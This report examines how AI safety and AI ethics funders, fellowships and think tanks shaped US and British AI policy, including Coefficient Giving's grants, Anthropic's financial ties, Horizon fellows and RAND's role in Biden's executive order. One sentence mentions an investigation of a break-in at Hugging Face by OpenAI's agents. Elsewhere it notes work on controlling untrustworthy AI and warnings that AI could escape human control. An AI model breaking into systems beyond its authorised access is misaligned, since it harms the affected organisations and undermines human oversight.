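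Some of Open Philanthropy's largest policy grants went to established institutions. In 2019 Georgetown University announced a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI, computer chips and national security. *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s, for work on AI and biosecurity. The reputations of Georgetown and RAND give their reports an advantage in Congress over those of a new institute. Open Philanthropy also funded people directly, for example through the Horizon fellowship, which places staff in government offices.

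### How much Coefficient Giving spends

Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as Matsakis reported it had spent in total on the dangers of future AI models up to October 2023.

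How much of this pays for policy work is unclear. The grants that Coefficient describes in the update are mostly technical:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. This is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.
- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.
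- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress.
- $10 million towards an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Together these come to about $308 million, and only Epoch AI's share is close to policy work. Technical research can still reach lawmakers. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a lawmaker who wants to know whether companies can control their systems would have good reason to read the findings.

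Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) classes nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as "long-term and existential risk", most of it for AI safety. About $150 million went to global health and development. The $490 million is $139 million more than Coefficient's own AI figure for the year. Biosecurity, which Coefficient reports separately, probably explains $65 million of the difference. The remaining $74 million could be policy grants, support for effective altruist groups, or grants that the two counts assign to different years.

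Jacobin also argues that AI safety no longer meets effective altruism's own test of neglectedness, because investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. But investors are paying for a share of Anthropic's future profits. Many of these grants pay people outside the company to check its work, which investors' money doesn't do.

A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the mathematicians' institute got its money 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient's staff also see it as part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist. A few grantmakers can therefore decide that a subject needs an institute and have one hiring soon afterwards. In October 2025 Coefficient published a call for more funders, conceding that it held a large share of the field's philanthropic money and asking others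 to correct its blind spots.

### Other donors, and the companies' lobbyists

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, doesn't depend on Coefficient for most of its money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the supply without his asking. *Politico* later put the gift at about $665 million. That market value overstates the cash the institute could spend, because selling so much of such a token pushes down its price.

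AI ethics work relies more on older American foundations. When Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that it had $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, had committed more than $200 million to AI that serves the public interest. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes a larger pledge, also from ten foundations, of $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair the initiative.

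Companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2024 OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $24 million.

| Money | Date | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and field-building | 2024 | $168 million | Commitments, some covering several years |
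| The same | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| The same | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments |
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | 2019 | $55 million | One grant over five years |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | 2023 | Over $15 million | Grants for AI and biosecurity |
| Buterin to the Future of Life Institute | 2021 | About $665 million | Market value of cryptocurrency |
| Five donors to DAIR | 2021 | $3.7 million | Start-up funding |
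| Ten foundations, public-interest AI | 2023 | Over $200 million | Joint pledge |
| Humanity AI (Omidyar Network) | 2025 | $500 million | Joint pledge over five years |
| OpenAI, federal lobbying | 2024 | $1.76 million | One year's reported spending |
| Anthropic, federal lobbying | 2024 | $720,000 | One year's reported spending |
| Meta, federal lobbying | 2024 | About $24 million | One year's reported spending, on all subjects |

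If Humanity AI's money is spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year. Coefficient committed about three and a half times as much to AI in 2025 and expected to commit more than ten times as much in 2026. These totals cover different kinds of work. Humanity AI funds education, labour, democracy and the arts, so a grant to help musicians respond to AI would count towards its total. Much of Coefficient's money pays for experiments on models, which need expensive computing. Neither total measures how many people on each side work mainly on legislation.

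The lobbying figures look tiny next to the grants because American law defines lobbying narrowly. A company has to report the cost of contacting federal officials about legislation and of preparing for those contacts. It doesn't have to include research papers, most advertising, lobbying in the states or gifts to super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The law also penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so they mostly pay for research and education. The totals are therefore a poor measure of who has more influence, since a million dollars of lobbying can buy many meetings about a single bill, while the same amount in grants might produce a few reports that no lawmaker reads.

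### Financial ties to AI companies

Critics also accuse effective altruist funders of a conflict of interest, because people who pay for scrutiny of AI companies have had money, friends and relatives inside those companies. The ties go back to 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, a reported $30 million (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was living with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these facts when it published the grant, which let outsiders judge the decision but did not make it more independent.

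The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz invested early and sat in on board meetings as a non-voting observer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety, led the first investment round. In 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, invested about $500 million. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Charities that had counted on grants from FTX's foundation lost them, and some had to return money.

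Anthropic's staff also have personal ties to the movement. Transformer reports that co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that a third, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post about becoming an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, also works at Anthropic. But Scribner notes that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

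The conflict could grow much larger now that Anthropic has gone public. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the seven pledges at $37.8 billion in total, using a *Forbes* estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8%. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. The flotation on 19 November valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If each co-founder still owned 1.8%, the pledges would be worth about $151 billion (7 × 0.8 × 1.8% of $1.5 trillion). The real figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares reduces existing owners' percentages.

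Many other employees plan to give too. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in donation matching, under which the company gave three dollars for each dollar that early hires donated. Some of this money will go to bednets or animal welfare, and some will probably go to non-profits that test Anthropic's models, study its safety claims or advise governments on how to regulate it.

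A founder who pledges to give away 80% of their shares has much less personal reason to want a high share price, but still has a charitable one. If they believe that each donation saves lives, they can see a strict law that lowers the share price as causing deaths. They may be sincere, which makes the bias harder to notice.

The recipients face their own version of the problem. Anthropic's revised safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that many employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the very non-profits that might review it. A reviewer could own no shares at all and still depend on people who do. Transformer found that organisations handle this differently:

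- METR, which tests the most capable models, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says that in practice it has been stricter than this.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from employees of AI companies.

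A non-profit with a strict policy like METR's gives up money that organisations competing for the same staff can accept. The policy also can't remove shared opinions, since many people at these organisations came to AI through effective altruism, as many at Anthropic did, and might be inclined to trust the company even without its funding.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, though pledges like the founders' are not legally binding. If he is roughly right, a fall in AI shares would reduce the budgets of the people checking the companies, perhaps just when a shortage of cash tempted the companies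 to cut corners.

Company wealth also reaches non-profits more directly. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation price, into a public benefit fund, and says it won't use them for lobbying or political giving. That promise appears to leave room for grants to think tanks. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million in grants to 208 US community organisations in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. Groups that speak for workers and local communities may therefore face the same questions about independence as the safety non-profits.

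### The November 2026 criticism

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presents the statement as a challenge to the company's "safety" branding. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause on its own in February, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

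More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to develop AI as fast as possible. This range makes the list hard to interpret, because people who want AI slowed down and people who want it sped up can dislike Anthropic for opposite reasons.

The day after the statement appeared, Connor Williams criticized the movement instead of the company in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the magazine AI Frontiers. He argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI systems take humanity's place, and that "humanists" should lead instead. His first objection is about money and his second is about philosophy. Publishing every donation and selling every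 share would answer the first, but would not address the concern about effective altruists who think AI systems might deserve to inherit the future. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a related argument about utilitarians at AI companies in the same magazine, so these criticisms come from overlapping circles.

Moskovitz came closest to replying for the funders, although he wasn't answering Williams. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article from the day of the flotation. In it, Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In early 2025 the couple had moved their stake, which would be worth billions of dollars by the flotation, to a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to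 name the non-profit, and outsiders can't tell whether the shares will pay for groups that evaluate Anthropic.

Karnofsky wrote in support of Anthropic's side of the argument months before the statement, when the company revised its safety policy. He favoured measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. This position is reasonable if less careful rivals would overtake a company that paused alone. It is also the position that best suits Anthropic's investors, and the company's critics see it as motivated reasoning.

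The Center's own history is some evidence against the view that the movement protects Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center, and Irving signed the statement a few months after Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution. Both were willing to attack a company in which Coefficient's main donor had invested. But Moskovitz was also publicly calling for a slowdown, so signing didn't contradict him. A better sign of independence would be a grantee that publicly opposed something Coefficient's donors or staff strongly wanted, and then had its grant renewed.

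### Whether grants change minds

Coefficient Giving's grantees tend to share its worries, and probably would even if its grants had never changed anyone's mind. In its call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient says it finds it plausible that AI could permanently disempower humanity or cause its extinction. People who find this absurd are unlikely to apply. Some grantees, such as CSET, didn't exist before Coefficient funded them, so they had no earlier views to change.

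To show that grants change views, a researcher would need to know what grantees published beforehand and what similar organisations did without the money. Suppose a think tank published two papers a year on catastrophic AI risk before its grant and six afterwards, while a similar think tank that Coefficient narrowly turned down went from two to five because ChatGPT had increased interest in AI. The grant would then account for about one of the four additional papers a year. The researcher would also have to check who wrote that paper. If it was a new employee who had always worried about extinction, the grant would have increased the think tank's output without changing anyone's views.

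The same comparison could test an accusation from Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. She says Coefficient refuses to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient turns down many proposals, including ones it considers good, so a refusal is weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if Coefficient regularly rejected groups that wanted to stop AI companies while funding weaker proposals from groups that wanted to work with them. Coefficient could check this using its records of whom it turned down and why.

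Lawmakers have reason to care about the funding even if it has never changed anyone's mind. If ten researchers sincerely worry about extinction and ten about discrimination, and donors pay eight of the first group but only two of the second to work on policy full-time, a congressional office will hear far more about extinction.

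## Fellowships, think tanks and advisers inside government

Donors can pay people to work in a congressional office as well as to talk to one. A US senator may have a policy adviser whose salary comes from a charity, and a federal agency may borrow an expert from a university or think tank for a year or two. Both arrangements are legal and have existed for decades. They became controversial in 2023, when journalists reported that donors linked to effective altruism were paying for AI advisers in some of the offices writing rules for AI.

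Fellowship programmes publish names, so where an adviser worked is usually easy to find out. Showing that the adviser changed a law or an order is much harder, because it requires a draft, an email or an admission, and few of these become public.

### How an outside organisation pays for a government adviser

Congress accepts this help because it has few technical experts of its own. It used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year by the end, according to Transformer. Republicans closed it in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

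The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs the fellowship at the centre of the controversy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 intake. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid test. Those accepted train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They then spend about two months talking to possible hosts, and nearly all find a place. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but fellows decide where to apply and the offices decide whom to take.

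Horizon then pays the salary while the host directs the work. A mid-level fellow gets $130,000 for a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits, and may be able to stay for a second year. Junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, get a $78,000 salary for a six-month post. In 2023, when the mid-level salary was $105,000, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

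The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the federal government, and either side can pay. Benjamin Buchanan went to the Biden White House from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to papers in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, though he says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

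The rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern advisers and their employers. Senate rules require a supervisor to report who pays a fellow, and House guidance tells offices not to give fellows work that benefits their sponsor. In federal agencies, the law bars borrowed staff from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. If a Horizon fellow helped draft a bill requiring AI developers to get a licence, the fellow would have no obvious conflict, because Horizon would earn nothing from the bill. But Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, a company that licensing could help or hurt. A rule that covers only the employer doesn't cover that investment.

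Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants a stricter rule barring fellows from working on any issue where their funder has a policy interest. That would end most specialist fellowships, since few donors pay to place experts on subjects they don't care about. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asks instead for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. A full count of fellows in the agencies is hard to get. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, a 2024 announcement by the Republican senator Ted Cruz.

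### Horizon and the offices that took its fellows

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) listed where they and their successors had gone. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were working for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, three federal departments, and think tanks that included RAND and CSET.

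The critics in the article feared that these fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant risks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, named bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as the problems likely to be neglected. She also thought that licensing, which people in Open Philanthropy's network supported, would protect the few companies able to comply.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue policy goals, ask applicants what they think of long-term AI risk, or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing them. The most awkward evidence for both is an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did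 not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The document suggests that Open Philanthropy hoped to attract people who shared its interests, though it did not set a test of belief. A programme that advertises through effective altruist networks will get many such people without screening anyone.

*Politico* showed that fellows worked in important offices, but it had much weaker evidence that they shaped bills. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs show two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI that September. Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science funding. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was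 working on the licensing plan.

The article does not identify a sentence in any bill that a fellow wrote. This is weak evidence that fellows wrote none, because a junior adviser's draft goes out under the senator's name. Blumenthal's plan is the most natural place to look for a fellow's influence, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to license advanced AI, so Blumenthal could have got the idea from him or from several people.

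RAND was another possible source. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. As many as 40 offices or committees could therefore have had a written plan for licensing without hosting a fellow.

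Horizon's claim to be independent of its donors rests partly on how it is funded. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy would be one funder among several, and that Horizon turns down donors who want particular policies. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate organisation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, enough for more than four years at its first-year rate of spending. Horizon may well make its own day-to-day decisions, but it would have found it very hard to grow without Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

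The programme has kept growing under President Trump, even though his administration has targeted effective altruism. Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni. The Examiner found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. After the White House issued two directives on AI security in June 2026, Horizon advertised a separate fellowship to move experienced people into executive offices as soon as possible.

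As with the early placements, it is hard to show that these fellows influenced policy. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on China's access to such chips, and the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Banks's office did not answer. Republicans who worry about China's army have their own reasons to support such a bill, so the fellow's presence is weak evidence of influence. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

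Fellows may matter more for what they do after the fellowship than for what they do during it. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time work in policy or government. Founders Pledge's earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100% but said it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers. It relied partly on interviews with fellows, who said the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. But they had all chosen to apply, so some would probably have found government jobs anyway.

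### TechCongress and the fellows whom technology companies help to pay

As an aide to Congressman Henry Waxman, Travis Moore had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a large technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, which had sent nearly 100 technologists to congressional offices by December 2023, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023).

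TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but stopped taking corporate money about two years before Bordelon's article. It relies on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Moore also avoids fellowships on a single technology and considers it a warning sign when an applicant wants to work only on AI. This makes it harder for a donor to buy attention for one subject, but TechCongress still has donors with views, such as Ford, which also funds work on AI's present harms.

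The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for 50 years, mostly with money from the government, foundations and non-profits. At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, told the head of AAAS that Congress needed AI specialists before the next yearly intake of fellows. Mundie then wrote to friends who ran technology companies. Within about two months AAAS had chosen six AI fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided roughly 35% of the money, and Horizon added $150,000.

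AAAS said that the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where fellows went. Horizon and Open Philanthropy defend themselves in the same way. The defence is limited in both cases, because a funder doesn't need to choose the fellow if it can expect almost any AI expert to share some of its assumptions. The companies also have a more direct interest than a charity does, since they sell the products that Congress might restrict. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

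Two of the six AAAS fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. Each senator therefore had one adviser whose salary came from Open Philanthropy and another whose salary came partly from AI companies. Attributing a senator's later decisions to one of these advisers would require explaining why the other didn't matter.

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, has the more basic objection that fellows usually leave Congress within a year or two, taking what they have learned with them. Two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but slightly under a third could. Offices had no money to hire the rest. Horizon's 90% is far higher only because it counts any job in policy or government, including at think tanks. Kosar would prefer Congress to hire its own experts, and Zwetsloot says he also looks forward to a day when programmes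 like his are unnecessary.

Companies also have cheaper ways to reach congressional staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that want Congress to override state AI laws.

### RAND and President Biden's executive order

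President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including the results of safety tests and how they protected the model from theft. California later used the same threshold in its own law. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, then its best model, with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.

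The order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ calculations a second or more. A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10²⁶ calculations in about 12 days.

RAND had contributed to this part of the order. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. That December, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for Section 4. RAND's spokesman described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

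Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a letter to Matheny (2024). He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The match is evidence that RAND persuaded the White House, but Alstott may instead have recommended measures in public that he already knew the White House wanted. In July, seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, so officials were interested in such measures before Alstott testified. Cruz quotes no RAND draft, and without one it is impossible to tell whether RAND proposed the thresholds.

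Even so, the evidence of influence is much stronger for RAND than for any Horizon fellow, because RAND accepts that it recommended some of the order's provisions. Its critics and defenders disagree about whether that was improper. An AI researcher, quoted by Liberty Nation from the *Politico* report, argued that a think tank may help officials carry out their own priorities, but that RAND had supplied the priorities and so become an "influence operation". RAND says that its job is to share research with policymakers. The two roles are hard to separate in practice, because an official who asks an expert how to regulate AI usually also wants to know what to regulate.

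Open Philanthropy's part in the order is less certain than RAND's. It made its 2023 grants to RAND in April and May, for Matheny to spend as he wished. Matheny and Alstott already had contacts in the White House, and Alstott was circulating his licensing plan in the same month as the first grant. The money could have paid for more staff to work on the order, but it can't explain why RAND's leaders held their views or why officials listened to them.

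In the order, Biden also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to develop guidelines for safe AI, and the government set up an AI Safety Institute there. Three days after he signed it, NIST told staff of the House Science Committee that it meant to give research grants to two outside groups, with no sign of a competition for the grants. On 14 December the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four colleagues wrote to NIST to complain. They said outside work on AI safety often lacked evidence and was hidden "behind secrecy", and cited a RAND report on biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review.

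The letter did not say who would get the grants. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (*Politico*, 2023) cites two unnamed people who said RAND was one of the two planned recipients. One of these sources worked for a large technology company, which may have had its own reasons to dislike RAND's proposals. NIST replied that it had decided nothing and was considering a competitive process. The complaint therefore shows that members of both parties distrusted the research, but not that RAND received the money.

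President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and companies no longer had to report their training runs. That week he also told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. RAND had got its ideas into force quickly through an executive order, which a president can issue or revoke without a vote in Congress. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June 2026 directives as a move back towards caution.

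### Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley Park summit

In March 2023 the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, without a new law. The plan contained little about extinction. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement after the meeting mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced an international summit on AI safety. He also put Ian Hogarth in charge of a new taskforce with £100 million. Hogarth, an investor, had just written a newspaper essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI".

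Some people around the taskforce had ties to effective altruism, including its adviser Paul Christiano, who had also advised Open Philanthropy. The taskforce studied and tested models but had no power to stop a company from releasing one, and Britain was not regulating advanced AI. *Politico* was therefore misleading when it wrote that October that researchers affiliated with the movement "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate the technology.

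Sunak's speech of 26 October is the clearest case of a British government text using words from the movement's network. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the risk of extinction, five months after the Center published it and about a year after Open Philanthropy gave the Center $5.2 million. However, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the sentence, and Sunak had met all three, so he may have taken it seriously because of them. In the same speech he told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said Britain would not rush to regulate, so the warning changed what he talked about and funded more than it changed the law.

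Days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, told Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. They objected that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, while large companies helped to set the agenda. They wanted him to deal with harms that people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being refused a loan because of a postcode. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day, saying that when a faulty algorithm cancels an old man's health cover, that is existential for him.

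Some of these critics did attend Sunak's summit, including the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study AI's effects on society. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed there warns of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, and also mentions fairness, bias and privacy. It is not binding, so adding a few words about bias committed the governments to very little.

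The government put money into addressing the risks of powerful models. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government that replaced his kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Transformer reports that the institute can pay more than the usual civil service limits, which helps it hire experts directly instead of borrowing them from charities. The summit did not lead to a comparable British body for discrimination or working conditions.

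### How AI ethics researchers have reached government

AI ethics researchers had already put their ideas into a White House document a year before Biden's order. In October 2022 the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and later one of Open Philanthropy's sharpest critics, was a co-author. It has five principles:

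- AI systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data.
- People should know when an automated system is making decisions about them.
- They should be able to reach a human being instead.

The Blueprint was not law, so companies could ignore it, but it still worried Republicans. In January 2023 Frank Lucas and James Comer, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, sent the White House 17 questions about it, as Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts* reports. They thought it contradicted the guidance on AI risk that NIST was about to publish. Lucas had now challenged work by ethics researchers, and in December he challenged work by safety researchers too.

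Part of the Blueprint then went into Biden's executive order. The order told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety. The practices it listed included checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and human review of adverse decisions. The order itself credits these practices to the Blueprint and NIST's framework, whereas the public knows about RAND's drafts only from reporting. The ethics researchers' work therefore reached the order too, whatever influence RAND had on Section 4.

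Section 4 put duties on companies that build the largest models, while the practices from the Blueprint applied only to the government's own use of AI. They would have protected someone denied benefits by a federal agency's software, but not someone ranked too low by a private employer's hiring program. The practices have lasted better than the reporting rule, though. The Trump administration replaced the budget office's instructions in April 2025, but the new version still requires agencies to test high-impact systems and give people a way to appeal.

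Ethics researchers have taken government posts as well. Sarah Myers West advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI and then became managing director of the AI Now Institute. Outside money on this side has drawn the same suspicion. Cruz complained in 2024 that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded the placement of associates at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was working on "algorithmic discrimination". Those placements don't prove that Schmidt wrote the office's policy, and the same is true of Moskovitz and the Horizon fellows in the Senate.

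In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) ask why research on AI's social effects so often fails to reach policymakers. The usual advice to academics is to translate their findings into simpler language. The paper examines two attempts to bring researchers and government officials together. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was a group of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits that NIST assembled in 2024 to help with its work on AI safety. Data & Society, the research institute where three of the four authors work, runs the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative to help researchers and officials learn from one another.

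They conclude that researchers need relationships with officials and an understanding of how government works, as well as clear writing. They add that government already has ways to bring researchers in, which many academics may not know about. Since most of them belong to the institute behind one of the two cases, they had unusually good access to it but were also partly judging their own organisation's work. Membership of a consortium with 200 others also gives a researcher little influence, because members can comment on guidance but the agency decides what to write.

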